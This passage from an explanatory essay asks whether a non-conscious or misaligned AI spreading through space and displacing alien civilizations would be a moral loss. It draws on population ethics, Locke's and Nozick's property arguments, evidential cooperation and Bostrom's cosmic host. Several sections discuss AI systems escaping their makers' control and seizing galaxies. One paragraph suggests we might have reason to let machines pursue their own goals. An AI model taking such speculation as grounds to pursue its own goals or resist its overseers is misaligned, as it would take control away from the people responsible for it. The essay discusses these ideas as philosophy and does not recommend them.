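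Buhler also cites Carl Shulman's argument that people who wanted to fill space with rich, happy lives would expand nearly as quickly as beings who wanted only to expand, since they could act on their values later. Even a long delay matters little in a race between galaxies, so selection between civilizations is probably weak. A commenter on Buhler's post thought selection within civilizations was also fairly weak. The people now competing to control advanced AI seem only somewhat more expansionist than average.

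Another commenter raised a case in which waiting wouldn't help. Perhaps developing the most advanced technology requires running programs that suffer. A civilization that refused would then fall behind one that was willing. A compassionate civilization could avoid this if there were other ways to reach the same technology, but nobody knows whether there are.

### Is a misaligned AI much like an alien?

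If aliens would use space about as well as humans, would a misaligned AI do so too? This question came up in a 2025 written discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, where MacAskill was an invited guest. One participant told Riché that the similarity hypothesis seemed implausible because people today have some control over what humanity does and none over what aliens do. The participant then asked what Riché thought about building a misaligned AI and letting it loose, which seemed fairly similar to letting other civilizations take over.

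Riché replied that the hypothesis was about the average value of the two kinds of civilization, not how much anyone could change it. The participant denied having misunderstood this, and argued that the future could go in many directions of very different value and that people could influence only humanity's future. This is a good reason to work on improving humanity's future, but it doesn't show that aliens would do worse if nobody interfered with either civilization.

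The comparison with a misaligned AI is weaker if the aliens still control their own civilization. They would have evolved as social creatures who could feel pain. Will Aldred, commenting on Buhler's post, suggested that AI systems that escape their makers' control lose much of this inheritance, so their goals are closer to a random selection from all possible goals. In the worked example, such an AI is worth 0 per unit of space, while aliens who kept control and stayed conscious might be worth nearly 1.

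But aliens may lose control of their AI too. If nearly all of them do, leaving the universe open would just let another civilization's misaligned AI take it over. The participant's comparison would then be right, and preemption would hardly matter.

### If alien futures are worse than nothing

The average value w can also be negative. Suppose 90% of conscious alien civilizations would create happy futures worth 1 per unit of space, and the other 10% would create miserable ones. For someone who counts that misery as ten times as bad as the happiness is good, w is 0.9 − 1, or −0.1. If 80% of displaced civilizations would be conscious, keeping them out gains about 0.05 per unit of space, so the non-conscious civilization ranks above the universe left open.

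Aliens could cause suffering without being cruel, either by accident or because it was useful for some other purpose. DiGiovanni argues that suffering may be simpler to produce than the things most humans value. If so, aliens with strange goals might create a lot of suffering and little that we would call good.

Someone who gives happiness and misery equal weight would welcome preemption only if they expected alien futures to contain at least as much misery as happiness. We know too little about aliens to rule this out, but the evidence about their values doesn't favour it. People who give suffering much more weight can favour preemption even if there is only a small chance of very bad alien futures. The correlation between alien outcomes and Earth's reduces the benefit of preemption for them and the harm for everyone else. If only 20% of the displaced civilizations would be conscious, the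 gain in the example shrinks from 0.05 to about 0.01.

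## Whether leaving less for others, or preventing their birth, is a moral loss

Even if the aliens that a non-conscious civilization displaces would have been conscious and lived well, the case against the civilization still needs its fifth premise, that it is a moral loss when such beings are left with less or never exist. Philosophers disagree about this premise, mainly because most of these beings would never exist.

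### Who loses

The possible losers fall into three groups:

- Existing aliens are alive now.
- Future aliens are not alive yet but will exist whatever Earth's machines do. They would have less space than they could have had.
- Prevented aliens would have lived if the machines had not taken the planet or galaxy where their lives would have begun.

Existing aliens probably have the least to lose. If the nearest ones live a billion light-years away, the machines won't reach them for at least a billion years, and an alien with a human lifespan will have died long before then. Existing aliens lose something only if they live extremely long lives, perhaps as digital minds, or care what happens to their descendants.

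The loss to future aliens is also easy to overestimate. Take the earlier example of a civilization that has 1,000 galaxies and loses the chance to settle 100 more. The civilization exists either way, but most of the individuals who would have lived in the extra 100 galaxies never exist. They are prevented aliens, like the members of a species that never evolved because the machines took its planet first. The inhabitants of the 1,000 galaxies lose only what the extra galaxies would have given them, such as scientific discoveries or a place to move to.

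The machines could also take a planet while people were living on it. Killing the inhabitants would be wrong under almost every moral theory, so the disagreement is about the other losses.

### Making people happy and making happy people

Total utilitarianism adds up everyone's welfare, so it counts all three groups, as the sums in earlier sections did. The philosopher Jan Narveson rejected this approach to new lives, writing in *Moral Problems of Population* (1973) that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If a happy person never exists, nobody misses out on the happiness.

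On what philosophers call a person-affecting view, one outcome can be worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Preventing aliens from ever existing is not worse for anybody, because those aliens never exist. So on this view, taking a lifeless galaxy is not a loss if the only effect is that nobody ever lives there.

Derek Parfit raised the best-known problem for such views in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), using the example of a community that can either conserve its resources or deplete them. Depletion makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for a long time afterwards. But the choice also affects who meets whom and when they have children, so the two policies eventually lead to entirely different people. If the later people's lives are still worth living, depletion is worse for none of them, since they would not have existed otherwise. Parfit thought there was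 plainly still something wrong with depletion.

Once an alien civilization learned that machines had taken the neighbouring galaxies, its members would change their plans, including their plans for having children. Later generations would then consist of different individuals from those who would otherwise have been born. On a strict person-affecting view, hardly anyone in those generations could complain about having less space.

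Parfit suggested that if the same number of people would live in either outcome, it is worse if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. By this principle, it is a loss if the same number of aliens live but in poorer conditions, even if they are different individuals. The principle does not cover outcomes with different numbers of people, and the main effect of losing whole galaxies is that fewer aliens would live.

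The philosopher John Broome found a problem with the idea of neutrality itself. We can adapt his argument to a planet where life is about to evolve. The machines could take the whole planetary system, so that no species ever appears. They could take everything except the planet, so that a species appears and lives modestly. Or they could leave the system alone, so that the same individuals flourish. If adding happy lives is exactly neutral, the modest outcome and the flourishing one are each as good as having no species. The two must then be equally good, but the flourishing outcome is better for every individual in it.

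A defender of neutrality can reply that we can't compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. That avoids the contradiction, but it also means we can't rank a non-conscious expansion against an open universe on the basis of the aliens whose births it prevents. The expansion would not be worse, better or equally good.

Many people who find Narveson's slogan attractive also think it would be wrong to create a child who was certain to live in agony. On their view, adding miserable lives makes an outcome worse, but adding happy lives does not make it better. Preventing a large alien population is then an improvement as long as a few of its members would have been miserable, even if 99% would have lived very well. On this version of the person-affecting view, the non-conscious civilization can therefore be better than the open universe. By the same reasoning, it would be better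 to have no more children on Earth, and most people would take that as a reason to doubt the view.

### When the value of a life depends on who else exists

Average utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the average welfare of everyone who ever lives. Suppose N individuals exist in any case, with average welfare c, and the machines prevent n others whose average would have been w. If the others had existed, they would have changed the overall average by

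**n(w − c) ÷ (N + n)**

Machines without welfare aren't counted in the average. If 1,000 individuals have an average welfare of 2, adding 100 with a welfare of 10 raises the average by about 0.7, so preventing their birth is a loss. If the 1,000 already average 10, adding the 100 leaves the average unchanged. If they average 12, adding the 100 lowers the average, so preventing their birth is a gain, even if they would have enjoyed their lives.

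The verdict therefore depends on who else exists. In *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, Tarsney and Thomas (2020) proved that if the population our choices don't affect is large enough, average utilitarianism gives the same rankings as adding up how far each affected life is above or below that population's average.

In one of two possibilities that Tarsney and Thomas consider, this background population consists mostly of small animals. By their very cautious count, about 7 × 10¹⁷ mammals have lived since the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs, and about 5 × 10²⁰ vertebrates have lived over the last 500 million years. The average welfare of such a population is probably close to zero and may be slightly negative. Almost any good life would then be above average, so preventing happy aliens from existing would be a loss.

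The other possibility is that advanced civilizations mostly determine the average. A single interstellar civilization of 10³⁵ individuals would outnumber the animals on a million planets, at 10²³ animals per planet, by a million to one. Tarsney and Thomas say that the average could then be very high, very low or anything in between. But the aliens whom Earth's machines prevent would probably have lived much like the aliens who determine the average. If so, w is close to c, and preventing them hardly matters.

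The result also requires a background population large compared with the one at stake, and Earth's animals would not be enough. By Bostrom's figures, one star could support 10²⁵ minds. If no other civilization ever existed, a single star's worth of happy minds would bring average welfare to within about 0.005% of their own, and filling the rest of the galaxy would raise it almost no further. So on the average view, the loss is very large if the machines prevent the only conscious civilization that would ever have existed, and probably small if there are many similar ones.

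Ignoring distant aliens and averaging only over the lives that our choices could affect might avoid this result, but Tarsney and Thomas show that it can make two people with the same theory work against each other. Suppose one person chooses between a life at welfare 0, which will soon be over, and a later life at −1. A second person then chooses between adding three people at 5 and adding one person at 6. Each averages only over lives still in the future. The first person picks the life at −1 because the second will then include it in the average and so prefer adding three people to adding one. Both would have preferred the life at 0 followed by the three people to this outcome.

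On other theories, extra lives are good, but each adds less value than the one before. If the value levels off across the whole universe, the result is close to the average view once many civilizations exist. If it instead levels off within each civilization, nearly all of the loss comes from species that never evolve, and person-affecting views don't count the members of those species. Bostrom (2024), in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, suggests that human values are easy to satisfy in this second way, since we would much rather be sure of one galaxy than have a 1% chance of 100.

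The table assumes that the aliens would mostly have good lives.

| Theory | Existing or future aliens get less | Prevented aliens never exist | Non-conscious expansion compared with an open universe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | Loss | Loss | Worse |
| Person-affecting, neutral about all new lives | Loss only if the same individuals exist either way | No loss | Slightly worse, or impossible to compare |
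| Person-affecting, but new misery counts | Loss only if the same individuals exist either way | Gain if some would have been miserable | Possibly better |
| Average welfare | Small loss if many others exist | Loss only if they would have been above average | Worse if few others exist, otherwise probably about equal |
| Value levels off within each civilization | Small loss | Large loss | Worse, mainly because some species never evolve |

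Neutrality about new lives also removes most of the value of humanity's own long-term future. Someone who accepts this view would choose between preventing a pandemic and preventing an AI takeover mainly by comparing their effects on people who would exist either way.

### Enough and as good

People can also object to what the machines do without adding up anybody's welfare. In *Two Treatises of Government* (1689), John Locke argued that people can come to own unowned things by working on them, at least where they leave "enough, and as good" for others. Someone who drinks from a river does not harm a thirsty neighbour who still has the rest of it. Locke also thought nobody should take more than they can use before it spoils.

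A civilization that takes every galaxy it can reach before its rivals does not seem to leave "enough and as good" for others. In the earlier example with two civilizations expanding at 90% of the speed of light, the latecomer keeps 6% of the space it could have had. But this objection applies equally to a good civilization from Earth. Locke's rule about waste does distinguish a good civilization from a non-conscious one, because it concerns using things to some "advantage of life", and turning a star into paperclips makes nobody's life better.

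Robert Nozick pointed out that Locke's requirement to leave enough for others, read strictly, forbids taking any part of a finite resource. The number of reachable galaxies is finite, so somebody will eventually take the last one and leave none for others. If that is wrong, taking the second-to-last was also wrong, because it left others with no galaxy they were allowed to take. The same reasoning applies to each earlier galaxy, back to the first.

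In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick therefore considered a weaker condition, which people violate only if they stop others from using something those others could already use. Taking away a chance to acquire something does not violate it. Aliens who have never visited a galaxy lose only such a chance if machines take the galaxy first, so the weaker condition would allow most preemption between galaxies. It would still forbid machines from blocking the sunlight of an inhabited planet.

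A simpler rule is that whoever takes something first owns it, which at least settles disputes without a fight. The expansion models assume that the first to arrive will have the power to keep a galaxy, but that doesn't give them a right to it. The rule also leaves open how much the first arrival gets. Nozick asked whether an astronaut who clears a patch of Mars would own the patch, the planet or the whole uninhabited universe. A probe that lands on one asteroid has at best a weak claim to the galaxy's 100 billion stars. If a machine that feels nothing can't own anything, it has no claim even to the asteroid, and aliens who took the galaxy later wouldn't wrong it.

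Native life has a better claim, because it was there first and depends on its planet. But this claim protects little beyond the home system. If one star in 10,000 had a living planet, the machines would give up only 0.01% of the stars by leaving all such systems alone. A species with only its home star could still support a civilization of up to 10²⁵ minds. Sparing home systems therefore avoids most of the loss for someone who thinks value levels off as each civilization grows, but almost none of it for a total utilitarian, because the machines still take the rest of the territory.

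It is less clear whether microbes have a claim to their planet. They presumably have no welfare, so the claim would have to rest on the value of life itself or on the interests of beings who might evolve from them. A lifeless planet has no natives who could have a claim, even if a civilization would have arisen there later. Like person-affecting views, arguments about property mostly protect beings who exist at some point, so they give little reason to object to preventing aliens from ever existing.

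### When the taker cannot do wrong

Rules about property govern how agents behave, so they may not apply to non-conscious machines. An asteroid is not an agent, so it breaks no rule when it sterilizes a planet, though the result is terrible. If the machines are not agents either, they do nothing wrong by filling the galaxy.

Machines may be open to blame in a way that asteroids are not. People blame companies for polluting rivers, even though companies feel nothing, partly because companies can understand a rule and change what they do. A superintelligent AI could presumably understand Locke's condition too. Whether that would make it blameworthy depends on whether blame requires only understanding or also a capacity for something like guilt. The aliens lose just as much either way, so the answer doesn't affect the ranking of outcomes.

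People can be to blame for what their machines do, even if the machines are not. If a farmer's goats eat all the grass on common land after he lets them loose there, the goats have done nothing wrong, but the neighbours can fairly complain about the farmer. Developers are in a similar position to the farmer if they release an AI that they have good reason to think will spread through space. Developers who took every reasonable precaution might be blameless, but the outcome would be no better.

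Someone can also object to releasing such an AI without accepting that an outcome with fewer happy aliens is worse. They need only think that people on Earth have no right to claim most of the reachable universe, in person or by machine.

### A policy we would want others to follow

Caspar Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017) offers a different reason to leave room for aliens, based on decision theory. It starts with a game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, in which twenty people who think in similar ways each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Anyone who cooperates gives each of the other 19 people $2, and anyone who defects keeps $5. Each person gets $38 if everyone cooperates, but only $5 if everyone defects.

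Each player does better by defecting, whatever the others do. But the players think alike, so a player who decides to cooperate has evidence that the others will too. Hofstadter concluded that they should all cooperate.

If the universe is big enough, it probably contains many civilizations that reason as we do but can never contact us. Some of them may be deciding how hard to work to stop their machines from overrunning their neighbours, some of whom may share our values. If we decide to protect the aliens near us, that is evidence that civilizations like ours are protecting the aliens near them. This gives us a reason to leave room even for aliens whose values we don't share.

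We can have reason to protect aliens even if they can't repay us. Oesterheld imagines a long list of people who don't know their positions on it. Each can either give $5 to the next person or keep $2. Each person probably has somebody before them who thinks the same way, so everyone has reason to give.

Cooperation can collapse if they know their positions. The first person has nobody to receive money from, so they keep the $2. The second expects this and does the same, and so on down the list. A civilization that reached empty galaxies before everyone else might reason like the first person. Oesterheld's solution is to commit to cooperating before learning one's position, or to use a decision theory that recommends acting as if one had. Humanity still knows little about its position, which is a reason to adopt such a policy before we find out.

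The connection between decisions also has to be strong enough. In a simple two-player case, Oesterheld finds that cooperating is worthwhile only if the benefit to the other player is greater than

**own cost ÷ (P − Q)**

where P is the chance that the other player cooperates if we do, and Q is the chance that they cooperate if we don't. If P is 80% and Q is 20%, the benefit has to be at least 1.7 times the cost. If they are 51% and 49%, it has to be 50 times the cost. Nobody knows which is closer to the truth for civilizations that have never met.

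Cooperation also achieves nothing if one side loses exactly what the other gains. Oesterheld's example is a queen who wants only paperclips and a king who wants only staples, each with 100 tons of steel. Giving steel to the other is no better than using it themselves. A good civilization from Earth that gave up a galaxy to equally good aliens would be in much the same position. Stopping a non-conscious expansion is a far better deal for us, because the galaxies we give up would otherwise have held nothing we value, and we lose only the effort spent on prevention.

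However, this kind of cooperation doesn't require consciousness. Oesterheld describes a man who believes that beings in purely computational universes feel nothing. If they reason as he does, he still has reason to promote what they want, because others may then promote what he wants. By the same logic, we might have reason to leave galaxies to non-conscious aliens, even though they don't count in welfare-based theories. We might even have reason to let Earth's machines pursue their goals, if similar machines elsewhere would approve.

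In *Implications of ECL* (ECL stands for "evidential cooperation in large worlds", the current name for Oesterheld's idea), Finnveden doubts that such considerations greatly reduce the value of aligning AI. Our choices are probably less closely connected to those of misaligned AIs than to those of evolved beings who have yet to build advanced AI.

Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, also estimated how much more we should care about the way a misaligned AI treats aliens. The calculation starts with f, how much we already care about benefiting an average alien civilization compared with our own. Finnveden assumes a one-third chance that our values will turn out to be fairly simple, such as promoting pleasure, in which case a third of evolved civilizations will share them. Otherwise, our values are complicated and we care about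 benefiting aliens 10% as much as benefiting ourselves. This makes f about 18%.

Finnveden then guesses that our decisions are a third as strongly connected to those of civilizations that don't share our values as to those of civilizations that do. Cooperation multiplies the importance of helping aliens by

**1 + ⅓ × (1 − f) ÷ f**

which is about 2.5. We should then care about benefiting an average alien civilization about 45% as much as our own, instead of 18%. If we use these figures for a in the worked example, the loss from a non-conscious expansion rises from 0.12 to 0.29 per unit of space.

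Finnveden calls the inputs "terrible" and thinks a more careful estimate would fall between 1.5 and 10. The multiplier is close to 1 for someone who already cares about aliens almost as much as about their own civilization. It is also close to 1 if nearly all the civilizations that decide as we do share our values, because we would then gain little evidence about anyone else.

The figures leave out aliens who care only about their own part of the universe, since they gain nothing from what happens elsewhere and so have no reason to take part. Oesterheld argues that we gain nothing by helping those who don't cooperate in this way. If the aliens near us are like that, the argument gives us no reason to leave them room unless cooperators elsewhere care about them.

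Cooperators would also have to agree on how to share the benefits. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, models this as a negotiation between parties who can't communicate and don't know exactly what the others want. One natural compromise is the Nash bargaining solution, which maximizes the product of everyone's gains from cooperating. But Treutlein found that some parties can occasionally do better by cooperating only with one another. Civilizations that expect to expand early might do this at the expense of those that expect to expand late.

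Like the decision weights that favour crowded universes, the whole argument has no force for someone who counts only what their choices cause.

### The cosmic host

Bostrom's 2024 manuscript takes the idea of cooperation further. The "cosmic host" in its title is the being or group of beings with the most influence at the largest scale. It could include civilizations that span galaxies, superintelligent AIs, the creators of a simulation we might live in, or gods. Bostrom thinks such a host probably exists, since there are several independent ways one could exist. Its members might have developed shared rules by dealing with each other directly or by predicting each other's choices.

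Bostrom argues that we would have reason to follow those rules. The host might treat us according to how we behave, and it might know more about morality than we do. Another reason is ordinary consideration for others. If everyone else in a train's sleeping compartment wants the window open, a passenger who is strong enough to close it anyway may still have a duty to leave it open. We should therefore try to make any superintelligence we build a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates and doesn't insist on getting its own way.

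An AI that seized every galaxy within reach would seem to be a bad citizen, but the host might still prefer a cooperative civilization of machines to an empty region, even if the machines felt nothing. Bostrom suggests that the host may want us to build superintelligence because it could then influence a region that it can't reach itself. The rules could also favour whoever arrives first. One of the ways Bostrom lists for the host to divide influence among its members gives more votes to civilizations that started earlier.

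*What can we say about the cosmic host*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, questions five assumptions behind the argument. The argument assumes that advanced civilizations are rational in some recognizable sense, coordinate across huge distances, and have stable preferences about the universe as a whole. It also assumes that those preferences give us reasons to act and that a superintelligence can discover them. Even if each assumption had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five are true would be only about 17%.

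The essay also distinguishes norms from domination. A rule that holds only because a stronger party can easily impose it is not a norm, and fear of punishment is a practical reason to obey it, not a moral one. Long delays would make agreements between distant civilizations hard to negotiate, and each side might be able to check only what the other did near their shared border. Some advanced civilizations might not care at all what happens elsewhere.

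Bostrom's most useful suggestion for our question is that it may be easier to give an AI goals that modest resources can satisfy than to make it fully share human values. This doesn't depend on there being a cosmic host. If a few galaxies were enough for it and it had no reason to seize more as a precaution, even a misaligned AI would leave most of the reachable universe open.
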